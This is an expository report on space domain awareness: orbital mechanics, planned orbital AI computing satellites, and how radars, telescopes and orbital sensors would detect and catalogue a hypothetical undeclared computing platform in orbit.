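# Space domain awareness networks and the cataloguing of objects in Earth orbit

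## Tracking objects in orbit, and what an undeclared computing platform would be

Space domain awareness is the knowledge of what is in orbit around Earth, where it is going, what it is doing and who controls it. Armed forces, space agencies, companies and amateur observers gather some of this knowledge, mostly with radars and telescopes on the ground. Their basic product is a catalogue that lists objects with their identities and current orbits. The best known is the US Space Force's public catalogue, which has tens of thousands of entries for working satellites, dead satellites, spent rocket stages and debris.

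Space domain awareness is broader than two older terms, space surveillance and space situational awareness. Space surveillance means using sensors to watch the sky, measure positions and keep the catalogue current. Space situational awareness adds prediction, above all of which objects will pass dangerously close to one another, and usually includes space weather. Space domain awareness also covers ownership, purpose and intent. The US military adopted this term in 2019, when it had come to treat orbit as a place where it might have to fight. Many writers treat space situational awareness and space domain awareness as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because a network can be very good at surveillance while its operators know little about what a given satellite is for.

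### Orbits and the numbers that describe them

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. At an altitude of 600 km, its speed is about 7.6 km per second and one orbit takes about 97 minutes. It needs no engine to keep moving, and gravity determines nearly all of its motion, so anyone who knows its position and velocity at one moment can calculate where it will be hours or days later. A catalogue depends on this predictability, because it means sensors only have to observe each object often enough to correct the calculation.

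A predicted orbit needs correcting. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of an orbit, an effect that analysts can compute. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere is harder to predict because it changes with the Sun's activity, and it affects everything in low orbit. Sunlight also pushes objects slightly, and a satellite with thrusters can change its path whenever its operator chooses.

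Position takes three numbers and velocity three more, so an orbit needs six. Astronomers prefer a set of six that is easier to picture, the orbital elements. The semi-major axis is half the longest diameter of the ellipse, and it determines how long a circuit takes. Eccentricity measures how stretched the ellipse is, with zero for a circle. Inclination is the tilt of the orbital plane to the equator. The right ascension of the ascending node is the direction, measured against the stars, of the point where the satellite crosses the equator going north, and it shows which way the tilted plane faces. The argument of perigee locates the lowest point of the orbit within that plane. The anomaly, finally, is the satellite's place along the ellipse at a stated time. An element set, the form in which catalogues distribute orbits, contains these numbers, the time to which they apply and usually a term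 for drag. (The traditional US format gives circuits per day instead of the semi-major axis, which amounts to the same thing.)

Most satellites fly in low orbit, up to about 2,000 km, and cross an observer's sky in minutes. Medium orbit lies between low orbit and the geostationary altitude of 35,786 km. Navigation satellites use it, circling the Earth about twice a day near 20,000 km. A geostationary satellite orbits above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so it stays over one point. Highly elliptical orbits dip to several hundred kilometres and then climb to about 40,000 km, where the satellite moves slowly and spends hours over one hemisphere. Russia's Molniya communications satellites used these orbits to serve the far north.

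Sun-synchronous orbits matter more for computing than other low orbits. When an orbit at 600 km is tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, the Earth's bulge rotates the orbit's plane by just under one degree a day. The Earth travels round the Sun at the same rate, so the plane keeps a nearly constant angle to the Sun all year. In a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, the plane follows the line between day and night, and the satellite stays in sunlight except for short eclipses during part of the year.

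### Computing satellites, built and planned

Sunlight is the main attraction of computing in orbit. A solar panel in dawn-dusk orbit produces roughly three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI. Operating in orbit also avoids the queue for a grid connection.

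Some computing satellites are already in orbit. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. The American start-up Starcloud flew an Nvidia H100 processor on a small satellite in November 2025. That same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its own AI chips on satellites in dawn-dusk orbit. SpaceX made the largest proposal in January 2026, when it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and satellite communications, for permission to operate up to one million data centre satellites.

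The FCC granted SpaceX a licence for Starmind, a constellation of one million satellites, on 25 November 2026. The licence covers six shells between 500 and 1,002 km, but the commission accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km (Canales, *Starmind*, 2026). According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), SpaceX must begin deployment by November 2033, reach a tenth of the million by 2035 and half by November 2038. Other companies' applications are still pending.

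Analysts disagree about how large orbital computing will become. Forethought's researchers estimate that it would cost the same as computing in data centres on the ground if launch prices fell to around $100 per kilogram, from roughly $1,500 today. They think it is unlikely to provide a meaningful share of total computing capacity before 2030, but find it credible that much of the new capacity built in the 2030s could be in orbit. Canales, an industry analyst who once worked for Viasat, a company that petitioned against the licence, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches annually, but regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. Canales also cites four independent cost models in which orbital computing costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as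 the same capacity on the ground.

Both forecasts concern commercial fleets. An owner with a reason for secrecy might willingly pay the premium to launch a single satellite, or a few dozen, before cost parity. Such an owner would not have to design the computer from scratch. NVIDIA (2026) announced a version of its Vera Rubin system for orbit, designed with SpaceX, which it intends as a reference design for other space companies to build on.

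AI governance rules that apply to computing assume that someone knows where the computers are. Data centres on the ground sit inside a jurisdiction. Forethought suggests that orbital computing could change AI governance, because developers could exploit uncertainty about which state's rules apply in space, and because cheap orbital computing probably depends on SpaceX, which now also owns a frontier AI laboratory. These are possibilities, not findings, but they give regulators, rival states and the public a reason to ask what could be in orbit without their knowledge.

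Starmind is about as openly declared as a constellation can be. SpaceX will have to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation, but these counts don't cover the work the processors do. The FCC's leverage comes from radio, while lasers carry the main traffic. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) lists what the order authorises, including radio links for backup, emergency control and supplementing the lasers. An operator in another country would answer to a different regulator, or only to its own government.

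### Four meanings of "undeclared"

A satellite is fully declared when its owner, or the owner's government, has told others that it exists, where it orbits and what it does. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires roughly this much from the states that have joined it. They must give the United Nations the basic orbital parameters and "general function" of each object they launch, though in practice the description of its function can be just a few words. An owner can fall short of this standard in four different ways, and each takes different evidence to expose.

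It is possible that no sensor has detected the platform and that nobody outside the owner's circle has reason to suspect it exists. Fragments the size of a marble normally go undetected. But a satellite weighing tonnes needs a rocket to reach orbit, and launches are conspicuous, so the owner would also have to disguise the launch or release the satellite unannounced during someone else's mission.

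Radars or telescopes may instead have detected the platform, perhaps many times, but analysts cannot link the observations to a launch or an owner. The observations are then kept among the uncorrelated tracks, which are sets of observations that match nothing in the catalogue.

A platform can also appear in the public catalogue with its orbit withheld. The United States lists its own reconnaissance satellites this way, giving a designation and a launch date but no element set, although the Space Force knows the orbit. This secrecy depends on the US government's consent, so it would suit an American agency or a close ally but would not help a company trying to hide from the US government.

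The remaining possibility is a satellite whose orbit is public and current, but whose owner has not disclosed its function or has misdescribed it. China has presented its Yaogan satellites as serving land surveys, crop estimates and scientific experiments, while Western analysts regard many of them as military reconnaissance satellites. An owner could likewise present a computing platform as a communications or Earth-observation satellite. Anyone could track it, but no catalogue would show what its processors were doing.

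The answer also depends on who is looking. The same satellite might be an unexplained point of light to an amateur, an entry with no published orbit to someone reading the public catalogue, and a routine target to a Space Force radar crew. "Would anyone know?" is therefore too vague to answer without specifying which fact about the platform is meant and who would know it.

### The reference platform

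Definite answers are easier to reach for a specific satellite. The test case here, called the reference platform, is a hypothetical undeclared satellite with the dimensions of AI1, SpaceX's planned first model. SpaceX has published more about AI1 than other developers have about comparable designs. The reference platform borrows only AI1's dimensions, and nothing suggests that SpaceX intends to hide AI1.

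*Starmind*, SpaceX's page on the programme, describes a satellite with a wingspan of 70 m, a deployed height of 20 m, a computing payload that draws 150 kW at peak and 120 kW on average, and a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kW per ton. The orbit is sun-synchronous, and TechSpot (2026) gives its altitude as 600 km. In a video that the Miami Herald quoted, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called such a satellite "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links.

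SpaceX has not published the area of the solar array, but the power fixes it approximately. Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces it, and an array turns some fraction of that into electricity:

power = area × 1,361 W/m² × efficiency

At an assumed efficiency of 25 per cent, a peak of 150 kW requires 150,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.25), or about 440 square metres, roughly the area of a basketball court. Cheaper cells yielding 250 watts per square metre, an efficiency of about 18 per cent, would need 600 square metres, and excellent cells at 30 per cent would need about 370. All of these areas fit the published span of 70 m, along which 440 square metres would form a strip a little over 6 m wide. This calculation excludes power for the satellite's pumps, lasers and thrusters, so the true area at a given efficiency is probably somewhat larger.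 The same relation can be used to estimate the power available for computing from an observed area.

The mass can be estimated from the last of SpaceX's figures, 70 kW per ton. Dividing 150 kW by that figure gives 2.1 tons, and dividing the average power by it gives 1.7. SpaceX does not specify which power or which kind of ton it used, so the estimate can be no more exact than "about 2 tonnes".

The radiator is the other large surface. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and in a vacuum heat can leave only as radiation. A panel at 60 °C that radiates well from both faces sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre, so shedding 150 kW takes about 120 square metres, plus extra area to offset the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Hotter panels can be much smaller, because radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Musk has said that running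 20 per cent hotter halves the radiator's mass, which fits this relationship, since 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07.

SpaceX has since enlarged the design. Buntz (2026), in *SpaceX unveils $100B Louisiana spaceport, targets 175 kW NVIDIA AI system*, reported in August that the first AI1, which Musk wants to launch in the last quarter of 2027, would carry a system rated at 175 kW on average and up to 250 kW at peak. Buntz also mentioned accounts of 75 m solar wings and 30 m radiator panels, and Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, put the satellites at 70 to 75 m. At 25 per cent efficiency, the array would need 735 square metres to supply 250 kW, or 515 square metres if it supplied only the average and batteries covered the peaks.

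The reference platform keeps the earlier figures because they are the only complete set, with span, height, power and a mass ratio for a single design. They also describe the smaller satellite. Whatever sensors can learn about its 440-square-metre array would be at least as easy to learn about a 735-square-metre one.

| | Reference platform | AI1 as revised in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average / peak computing power | 120 / 150 kW | 175 / 250 kW |
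| Span | 70 m | about 75 m |
| Array area at 25% efficiency, from peak power | about 440 m² | about 735 m² |
| Mass | about 2 tonnes | not published |

The platform has little computing capacity compared with a data centre on the ground. TechSpot likens one AI1 to a single AI server rack, and ground data centres hold thousands of racks. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), estimated the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest operating site, at 946 megawatts. Matching that would take about 7,900 reference platforms at 120 kW each, or about 5,400 of the revised design.

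A fleet of 7,900 two-tonne platforms is plausible. SpaceX already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, and the platforms would fill a little over a hundred Starships by weight, at the 150 tonnes per flight that Forethought assumes for a fully reusable vehicle. Keeping the fleet secret would be harder. Each platform would hold only one rack, so an owner who wanted to hide a data centre would have to keep thousands of separate objects, each in its own orbit, from being found or understood.

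## Detection: how radars and telescopes find objects

Detection means that a sensor registers a signal from an object, whether or not anyone knows which object it is. A radar registers echoes of the radio waves it sends out, and most telescopes register reflected sunlight. Both also pick up noise, so operators set a threshold and treat any signal above it as a possible object. A lower threshold reveals fainter objects but also produces more false alarms.

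In an uncued search, a sensor watches a region of sky for any object that passes through it. In cued tracking, operators use a predicted orbit to point the sensor where the object should be. Operators can't predict the orbit of a satellite they don't know about, so they must first find an undeclared satellite through an uncued search, unless its launch reveals it.

Searching for an object without a cue, such as its catalogue orbit, takes far more computation. *Detecting space objects with Earth-observation radar satellites* (Vierinen, Scholtz and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with and without a cue on recordings from Sentinel-1, a European series of satellites that map the ground by radar. The blind search for one piece of debris tested about 4.6 billion combinations of distance, speed and acceleration for every group of 16 pulses. A search that started from the catalogue orbit tested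 13,185, about 350,000 times fewer. The blind search found the debris, but it also produced 676 false peaks in less than two seconds of data, all from ground reflections. A radar pointed at the sky gets less interference from the ground, but its processor still has to allow for many possible motions.

### The radar equation

A radar antenna concentrates its power in one direction, but the beam still spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance to the target. The target scatters part of the wave, and the echo spreads in the same way on its return. The two losses multiply, so the received echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. At ten times the distance, the same object's echo is one ten-thousandth as strong.

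What decides detection is the ratio of the echo to the noise. In the form that Vierinen and colleagues use, the radar equation is

signal ÷ noise = (P × Gₜ × Gᵣ × λ² × σ × t) ÷ ((4π)³ × R⁴ × L × k × Tₛ)

P is the transmitted power, Gₜ and Gᵣ are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas (how strongly each concentrates the beam), and λ is the wavelength. The radar cross-section, σ, expresses how strongly the target reflects radar as an area, which can differ greatly from the target's physical area. The time t is how long the radar transmits while its processor adds up the echoes. L represents losses, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Tₛ is the noise expressed as a temperature.

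Designers can compensate for a weak echo by using more power, using a larger antenna or adding up echoes over time, which engineers call integration. Integration works fully only if the processor corrects for the target's motion, so that the waves from successive pulses line up crest to crest. The target also has to stay in the beam. *Development of the first Portuguese radar tracking sensor for Space Debris* (2021) describes a design that allowed for only 20 pulses because debris would cross the antenna's narrow beam so quickly.

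### The reference platform as a radar target

A sphere 10 cm across, the usual benchmark for what radars can track in low orbit, has a geometric cross-section of 0.00785 square metres. If the reference platform has a radar cross-section of 100 square metres, its echo at the same range is about 12,700 times as strong as the sphere's, a difference of 41 decibels. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of range, so a given radar can detect the platform 10.6 times farther away than the sphere.

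| Range at which the radar just detects a 10 cm sphere | Range at which it just detects the platform | Extra signal needed at 35,786 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 10,600 km | 129 times |
| 2,000 km | 21,200 km | 8 times |
| 3,000 km | 31,900 km | 1.6 times |

In low orbit this leaves a wide margin. A platform at an altitude of 600 km is at most about 2,830 km from any radar that has it above the horizon. At that distance, the weakest radar in the table would receive about 200 times the echo needed for detection, or twice the echo needed if the platform's cross-section were only 1 square metre. Such a platform could go undetected only if no search beam crossed it.

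At geostationary distance, the same radar falls short by a factor of 129. Integration is the practical way to close the gap, because the signal grows in proportion to the integration time t. If a twentieth of a second is enough at the edge of the radar's normal range, detecting the platform at geostationary distance would take about six and a half seconds. A geostationary satellite hardly moves in the radar's sky, so operators can integrate for that long if they know its position. Searching is harder, because a radar that takes 129 times as long on each patch of sky can check only a 129th as many patches in a night, and the narrow beam of a long-range radar covers a very small patch.

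The cross-section of 100 square metres is an assumption, and a real platform's echo would vary greatly as its flat panels turned. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section, so a cross-section ten times smaller shortens the range by a factor of only 1.8.

### Radar fences

A radar fence keeps a thin, wide sheet of radio energy fixed in the sky and detects objects that fly through it, so it can find an object without a prediction of where to point. The United States installed its first in 1961. Glaus's *End of an era for AFSSS* describes three transmitters and six receiving stations along the 33rd parallel, from Georgia to California. The transmitters sent a fan of energy straight up, and a satellite that crossed the fan scattered some of the energy back to the receivers.

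The fence worked near 217 MHz, in the VHF band, according to ARRL's *US “Space Fence” Shut Down*. Its 1.4 m wavelength limited what it could find, because an object's radar cross-section falls sharply when the object is much smaller than the wavelength. *On the detection and tracking of space debris* (2013) explains this effect for the similar wavelengths of FM radio. At 217 MHz, the echo from a 10 cm sphere is only about a fortieth of what its geometric area suggests, while a satellite tens of metres across is not affected.

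The Air Force closed the VHF fence in 2013, after 52 years, because of automatic budget cuts. It expected to save more than $14 million a year. Glaus reported at the time that the closure had no noticeable effect on most measures of the wider network's performance, partly because other radars had changed their operating modes to compensate.

France's fence-like radar, GRAVES, has been in service since 2005. It transmits at 143 MHz from a site near Dijon, and an array of antennas in Provence, nearly 400 km away, picks up the echoes. The transmitter and receiver have to be so far apart because GRAVES transmits continuously instead of in pulses. Without pulses to time, it measures each echo's direction and Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by the object's motion, and analysts compute the orbit from these measurements. The radar's wavelength of about 2 m makes it better suited to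 detecting satellites than small debris.

Space Fence, the successor to the American fence, is on Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands and entered service on 27 March 2020. It works in the S band, between 2 and 4 GHz, where wavelengths are around 10 cm. *USSF announces initial operational capability and operational acceptance of Space Fence* (Shimkus, 2020) describes it as the most sensitive search radar in the US network, able to detect objects as small as a marble in low orbit.

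Space Fence has separate flat arrays for transmitting and receiving, each made of thousands of small elements. Instead of moving a dish, computers steer many beams at once by adjusting the timing of the signal at each element. According to Haimerl and Fonder's *Space Fence System Overview*, the radar keeps a fence of beams up continuously, and when an unknown object crosses it, other beams follow the object across the sky to collect a long track, which gives a more accurate first estimate of its orbit. Operators can also create a "micro fence", a small extra search volume around the expected path of an object of interest. In one simulation, a micro fence along the path of a suspected break-up detected nearly 1,000 new fragments while the main fence kept operating.

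The design history of Space Fence shows how expensive it is to search higher orbits. The Air Force first wanted the radar to provide uncued coverage of medium orbit as well as low orbit, which required a design with 78,000 transmitting and 300,000 receiving elements at each site, about three times the size of the final version. When the Air Force saw the estimated cost, it dropped continuous searching of medium orbit and chose to cover that region through cued tasks instead. Space Fence can still track objects out to geostationary orbit, but operators normally have to tell it where to point. They can also temporarily shift search effort from low to medium orbit, though the amount of sky covered then depends on the size of object they want to find.

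### How a site's position limits what it detects

A satellite's inclination sets the highest latitude it passes over. One tilted 20 degrees to the equator never goes farther north than 20 degrees, so the VHF fence at 33 degrees missed it. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) counts about 600,000 computing satellites in SpaceX's plans at inclinations between 26 and 32 degrees, and many of those would have stayed south of the old fence. Kwajalein, at 9 degrees north, is much better placed to detect them. A sun-synchronous satellite is tilted about 98 degrees and passes over every latitude up to 82 degrees, so nearly every radar site in the world has a chance to detect it.

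How often a radar fence can detect a satellite depends on the width of the radar's field of view. The Earth turns about 24 degrees while a satellite at 600 km completes one orbit, so successive ground tracks cross the equator some 2,700 km apart, and the fence can detect the satellite only if one of those tracks passes through its field of view. Haimerl and Fonder, who worked for the radar's builder, Lockheed Martin, describe a standard called assured coverage, which requires the fence to be wide enough at a given altitude to offer at least one chance of detection each time the satellite's orbital plane passes the site. The Kwajalein site meets this standard on its own down to 800 km. A second site in Australia was meant to lower the limit to 550 km, but it had no funding when the radar entered service.

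The reference platform, at 600 km, would therefore fly below the existing site's assured coverage, but the site could still detect it. The early requirements called for a fence reaching 60 degrees to either side of the vertical. At 600 km, that fence spans about 1,700 km, or 63 per cent of the gap between successive ground tracks. The site passes under the orbital plane twice a day, so a satellite in an ordinary orbit would probably cross the fence within a day and almost certainly within a week.

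A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit at an altitude of about 567 km makes exactly 15 circuits a day and repeats the same ground track daily. In principle, its owner could place that track so that it always passed outside one particular radar fence, but would have to fire thrusters regularly to hold it there. Avoiding detection gets much harder with every additional radar at a different longitude or latitude, and the owner would have to know where all of them were, including any that can move.

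The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that the Space Fence radar tracked cherry-sized objects in low orbit during trials, but that its single site lacked the power to track all of them continuously. The radar's settings were also poorly suited to small cube-shaped satellites, because their radar cross-sections changed more than the designers had expected. In an earlier assessment, DOT&E (2020) found that the radar met its accuracy requirements in low orbit but did less well on some objects in medium and geostationary orbit.

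Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) proposed measuring the radar's performance on about 1,500 objects from the public catalogue, grouped by altitude, inclination and size. This is a sensible way to estimate the chance of detecting a typical object in each group. It is a weaker guide to detecting unknown or deliberately hidden objects, because somebody has already found every object in the sample, and an owner trying to avoid detection would not choose a typical orbit.

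### Commercial radars

LeoLabs, an American company, sells tracking data from its own radars. LeoLabs' *A Global Radar Network for Persistent Orbital Intelligence* divides them into four classes:

- Tracker, the oldest and most numerous, follows satellites and debris larger than 10 cm from sites in Australia, the Azores, Costa Rica, New Zealand and Texas. Another is in development in Argentina.
- Seeker, in Arizona, has more power and a wider field, which suits it to searching for newly launched foreign satellites. LeoLabs lists tracking in medium and geostationary orbit as research.
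- Scout is a transportable S-band radar for filling gaps in coverage.
- Ranger, still in development, is meant to follow debris down to 2 cm.

LeoLabs's Scout radar is most useful for finding an undeclared platform, because it searches without cues and can be moved. LeoLabs (2026) announced in June that it had deployed the first Scout radar, Scout-S, somewhere in the Indo-Pacific. The radar fits in a standard 20-foot shipping container. It follows a satellite for several minutes of a single pass, whereas earlier radars could follow one for only seconds, and it has detected an object as low as 230 km. LeoLabs says the radar also tracks Chinese Yaogan satellites between 800 and 1,000 km.

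These figures come from a vendor, but detecting the reference platform does not depend heavily on their accuracy. Any radar that can track 10 cm debris at a given distance has about 41 decibels of margin when tracking a satellite with a cross-section of 100 square metres at that distance. LeoLabs' radars matter because the company owns the data and can sell them to customers outside the US government.

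### DARC and the geostationary belt

The United States, Britain and Australia are building the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC), a network of three radar sites, to track objects in geostationary orbit. Each site combines many dishes to act as one much larger antenna. In the first demonstration, in Western Australia, seven of a planned 27 dishes worked together to track satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman says first DARC test validates radar tracking capability* (2025). Combining dishes raises the power and gain in the radar equation, so each target needs less integration time.

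The U.S. Space Force's *New Deep Space Radar Capability Employed Early* reports that DARC supports space domain awareness out to geosynchronous orbit, with higher sensitivity, better accuracy and more capacity. U.S. Space Command has been able to use the system since September 2025, when testing was not yet complete. A crew at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida operates it.

One site cannot watch the whole geostationary belt. At most about 45 per cent of the belt is above the horizon from Western Australia, and a satellite over the Americas never rises there. The second site will be in Wales, where construction should begin in April 2027, according to *Deep-Space Radar on Track Despite Early Construction Delays, Space Force Says* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, July 2026). The Space Force prefers Lake Kickapoo in Texas, which once housed the main transmitter of the VHF fence, for the third site.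 It hopes to begin operations there in 2030, according to *Space Force Taps Texas Site for New Deep Space Radar* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was less optimistic and expected all three sites by December 2032.

Until the network is complete, the allies will not have continuous ground-based radar coverage of the whole belt. Telescopes do most of the searching at that altitude, where they have a physical advantage over radar.

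### How bright a satellite looks

Telescopes detect sunlight reflected by a satellite. This light spreads out only on its way from the satellite to the telescope, so its brightness falls with the square of range, whereas a radar echo falls with the fourth power because the radar's signal also spreads out on its way to the satellite. Moving a satellite from 1,000 km away to geostationary distance weakens its radar echo by a factor of about 1.6 million but its reflected light by a factor of only about 1,280. For this reason, space surveillance has long used radars mainly for low orbits and telescopes for higher ones.

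Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A larger number means a fainter object, and five magnitudes are a factor of 100. The simplest useful model treats a satellite as a matt sphere that scatters light diffusely, with no mirror-like flashes. For such a sphere, the formula that Boley and colleagues use is

m = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2aA ÷ 3π²) × ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R

The first number is the Sun's magnitude. A is the sphere's cross-sectional area in square metres, a is its albedo (the fraction of light it reflects), and R is the range in metres. The phase angle φ, in radians, is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer. At zero the observer faces the fully lit side, and at 90 degrees half of the visible disc is lit. The atmosphere dims the satellite by a further 0.15 magnitudes when it is overhead, and by more when it is near the horizon.

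The reference platform has an area of 440 square metres and an albedo of 0.1, so a × A is 44. In geostationary orbit at full illumination, the area term contributes −2.4 and the range term +37.8, which gives magnitude 8.6, or about 8.7 seen through the atmosphere. That is too faint for the naked eye, whose limit is around 6 in a dark place, but ordinary binoculars would show it. At 1,000 km and a phase angle of 90 degrees, the area term is −1.2 and the range term +30.0, so the platform's magnitude is 2.0, about as bright as the Pole Star.

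Both numbers could be wrong by several magnitudes. Boley and colleagues found that the sphere model reproduced the average brightness of early Starlink satellites, but only with an albedo of 0.2. They also put the total area of SpaceX's planned satellites, including radiators, at about 800 square metres. Using both values would make the platform 1.4 magnitudes brighter. The platform could also be much fainter, because a flat array can nearly vanish when seen edge-on. If it reflected a hundred times less light than the model predicts, it would still reach about magnitude 13.6 in geostationary orbit, bright enough for the telescopes that survey the belt.

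A satellite's motion, as well as its brightness, affects how easily a telescope can detect it. A satellite at 600 km crosses the sky so quickly that its light smears over many camera pixels, and each pixel collects it only briefly. A geostationary satellite stays fixed relative to the ground, so a telescope that stays still during an exposure records the satellite as a point and the stars as streaks. Software can then pick out the points.

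### When telescopes cannot work

Radars work in all weather and at any hour (*Space Debris*, 2020). Ground-based telescopes generally need a clear, dark sky and a sunlit target. In daylight, the bright sky hides all but the brightest satellites, and cloud can prevent observations at a site for days.

The Earth's shadow limits telescope observations of satellites in low orbits more than those in high ones. The shadow is roughly a cylinder as wide as the Earth, stretching away from the Sun, and a satellite inside it gets no direct sunlight. A satellite straight overhead at 600 km enters the shadow once the Sun is about 24 degrees below the observer's horizon, so at most latitudes it is dark in the middle of the night. A geostationary satellite is so far out that it enters the shadow only around the equinoxes, for at most about 70 minutes a night.

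A platform in a dawn-dusk orbit is nearly always in sunlight, but it stays close to the line between day and night, so it is below the horizon for an observer deep in the night side. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) concludes that data centre satellites in such orbits would be above the horizon only during twilight. The geometry at 600 km is consistent with this. Near an equinox, the platform is at most about 38 degrees above the horizon when the Sun is 6 degrees below it, and at most about 7 degrees when the Sun is 18 degrees below and the sky becomes fully dark. At the equator, the Sun takes about 48 minutes to sink from 6 to 18 degrees below the horizon.

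When a telescope can observe a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit depends considerably on season and latitude. At middle latitudes, the satellite is highest during the day in summer, while in winter it is up in late twilight and some of the night. Poleward of about 60 degrees, part of its orbit stays above the horizon throughout the long winter night. A telescope in northern Norway or Antarctica could therefore watch for the satellite in midwinter far longer than one in Hawaii.

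Moonlight can make some satellites visible while they are in Earth's shadow. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) presents observations of the International Space Station and China's space station lit by the Moon. However, full moonlight is about 14 magnitudes fainter than sunlight. By the sphere formula, the platform at 600 km would dim from about magnitude 1 to about 15 while still moving quickly across the sky, so moonlight would be more useful to observers with large telescopes than to amateurs. The platform's radiators also glow in the infrared, in sunlight and in shadow, but ordinary surveillance telescopes work mainly in visible light.

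Telescopes also cannot observe the part of the sky near the Sun, because stray sunlight floods their optics and the satellites in that direction have mostly their unlit sides facing the telescope. At a phase angle of 150 degrees, the sphere model gives a satellite about 1/67 of its brightness at full illumination. Ground telescopes avoid most of this problem by working at night, but telescopes in orbit do not have that option.

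### Telescope networks

The main American network for tracking objects in high orbits is Ground-Based Electro-Optical Deep Space Surveillance (GEODSS), with sites in New Mexico, Hawaii and on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The U.S. Space Force is replacing the network's equipment. The upgraded system in New Mexico entered full service in June 2025 and the one on Maui on 10 April 2026. According to the Space Force's *Visibility in space magnified*, the upgrade doubles the field of view and the search speed and more than triples the sensitivity. A threefold gain in sensitivity lets a telescope detect objects about 1.2 magnitudes fainter.

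The extra sensitivity is unnecessary for a platform of magnitude 8.6. The wider field and faster search matter more, because they shorten the time between visits to each part of the sky, and so the time a new arrival could sit in geostationary orbit before a camera recorded it. The Space Force says the upgrade reveals objects that were previously "too dark, too small, or too close to one another". Separating close objects matters because an owner might try to hide a platform by parking it beside a known satellite, hoping their images would merge.

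The Space Surveillance Telescope is in Exmouth, Western Australia. The US defence research agency DARPA and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it, and the US and Australian governments moved it there from New Mexico and declared it operational on 30 September 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Texas and U.K. Second and Third DARC Sites*. It observes parts of the southern sky that northern sites cover poorly or cannot see.

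Companies use many small telescopes instead of a few large ones. ExoAnalytic Solutions operates several hundred around the world, mostly to watch the geostationary belt, and Slingshot Aerospace runs another network, which includes cameras that can detect some geostationary satellites in daylight. Small telescopes can detect most large satellites at that height, and spreading them widely is the best way to limit the time lost to cloud. If cloud covers each of five distant sites half the time, independently of the others, all five are clouded over at once only about 3 per cent of the time. Because these companies sell their observations, an owner trying to conceal a satellite would have to hide it from their customers as well as from the US government's telescopes.

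### Sensors in orbit

Sensors in orbit avoid weather and the daytime sky, and some can approach their targets. The American satellites of the Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program (GSSAP) drift near the geostationary belt and carry visible-light and infrared cameras. The United States has launched eight since 2014, most recently a pair on 12 February 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Geosynchronous Space Situational Awareness Program* lists seven as active. Two more are in production, and the Space Force is pursuing a commercial programme, RG-XX, to supplement or follow GSSAP.

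A camera 100 km from a geostationary satellite receives about 128,000 times as much light from it as the same camera would on the ground directly below. That makes GSSAP excellent for examining a known object. It is less suited to a broad search, because the geostationary belt is about 265,000 km around and an inspector close to one satellite is far from most of the others. GSSAP is of little use for observing a platform in low orbit, since its satellites are tens of thousands of kilometres away.

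Radar satellites built to map the ground may one day contribute more to detecting objects in orbit. Sentinel-1 orbits at about 693 km with its beam pointing downward, so a satellite at 600 km would sometimes cross the beam at short range. Its echo would then be much stronger, because echo strength falls with the fourth power of range. Vierinen and colleagues identified 76 catalogued objects in about 21 minutes of Sentinel-1 recordings, including working satellites, rocket stages and debris, at ranges from 42 to 493 km. The raw data are public, so in principle someone without a radar could use them to find an undeclared satellite. However, the researchers found nearly all of their objects by starting from catalogue orbits. Their blind search required so much computation that they limited it to about 2.2 seconds of recordings, which they chose because the catalogue showed that debris would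 be passing through the beam.

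## Cataloguing: how a detection becomes a known object

A single detection tells an operator only that something was in a certain place at a certain moment. To catalogue the object, the operator also needs an orbit accurate enough to find it again and, usually, the launch it came from. Most of the work in between is data association, which means deciding which observations, made by different sensors at different times, belong to the same object. Schumacher's 1996 paper *Prospects for Improving the Space Catalog*, on how the US Navy's space command maintained the catalogue, calls this the essential problem of space surveillance. Schumacher compares the network of the time to 24 outfielders trying to catch 9,500 balls. The network could manage because satellites come round again, giving the sensors more chances to observe them.

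The sensors produced up to 80,000 observations a day, according to Satellite Times, but the network still could not follow every object continuously. Operators therefore checked periodically that each object was where they had predicted.

### Matching a track to a known orbit

While a satellite is in a radar's coverage, the radar records a series of observations, called a track. The site's computer then compares the track with the predicted positions of catalogued objects. This was particularly simple for the old VHF fence because its beam was thin. The Navy could calculate when and where every catalogued satellite would cross the beam during the next 36 hours, sort the crossings by time and look up each new detection in the list. At least 97 per cent of detections had a match.

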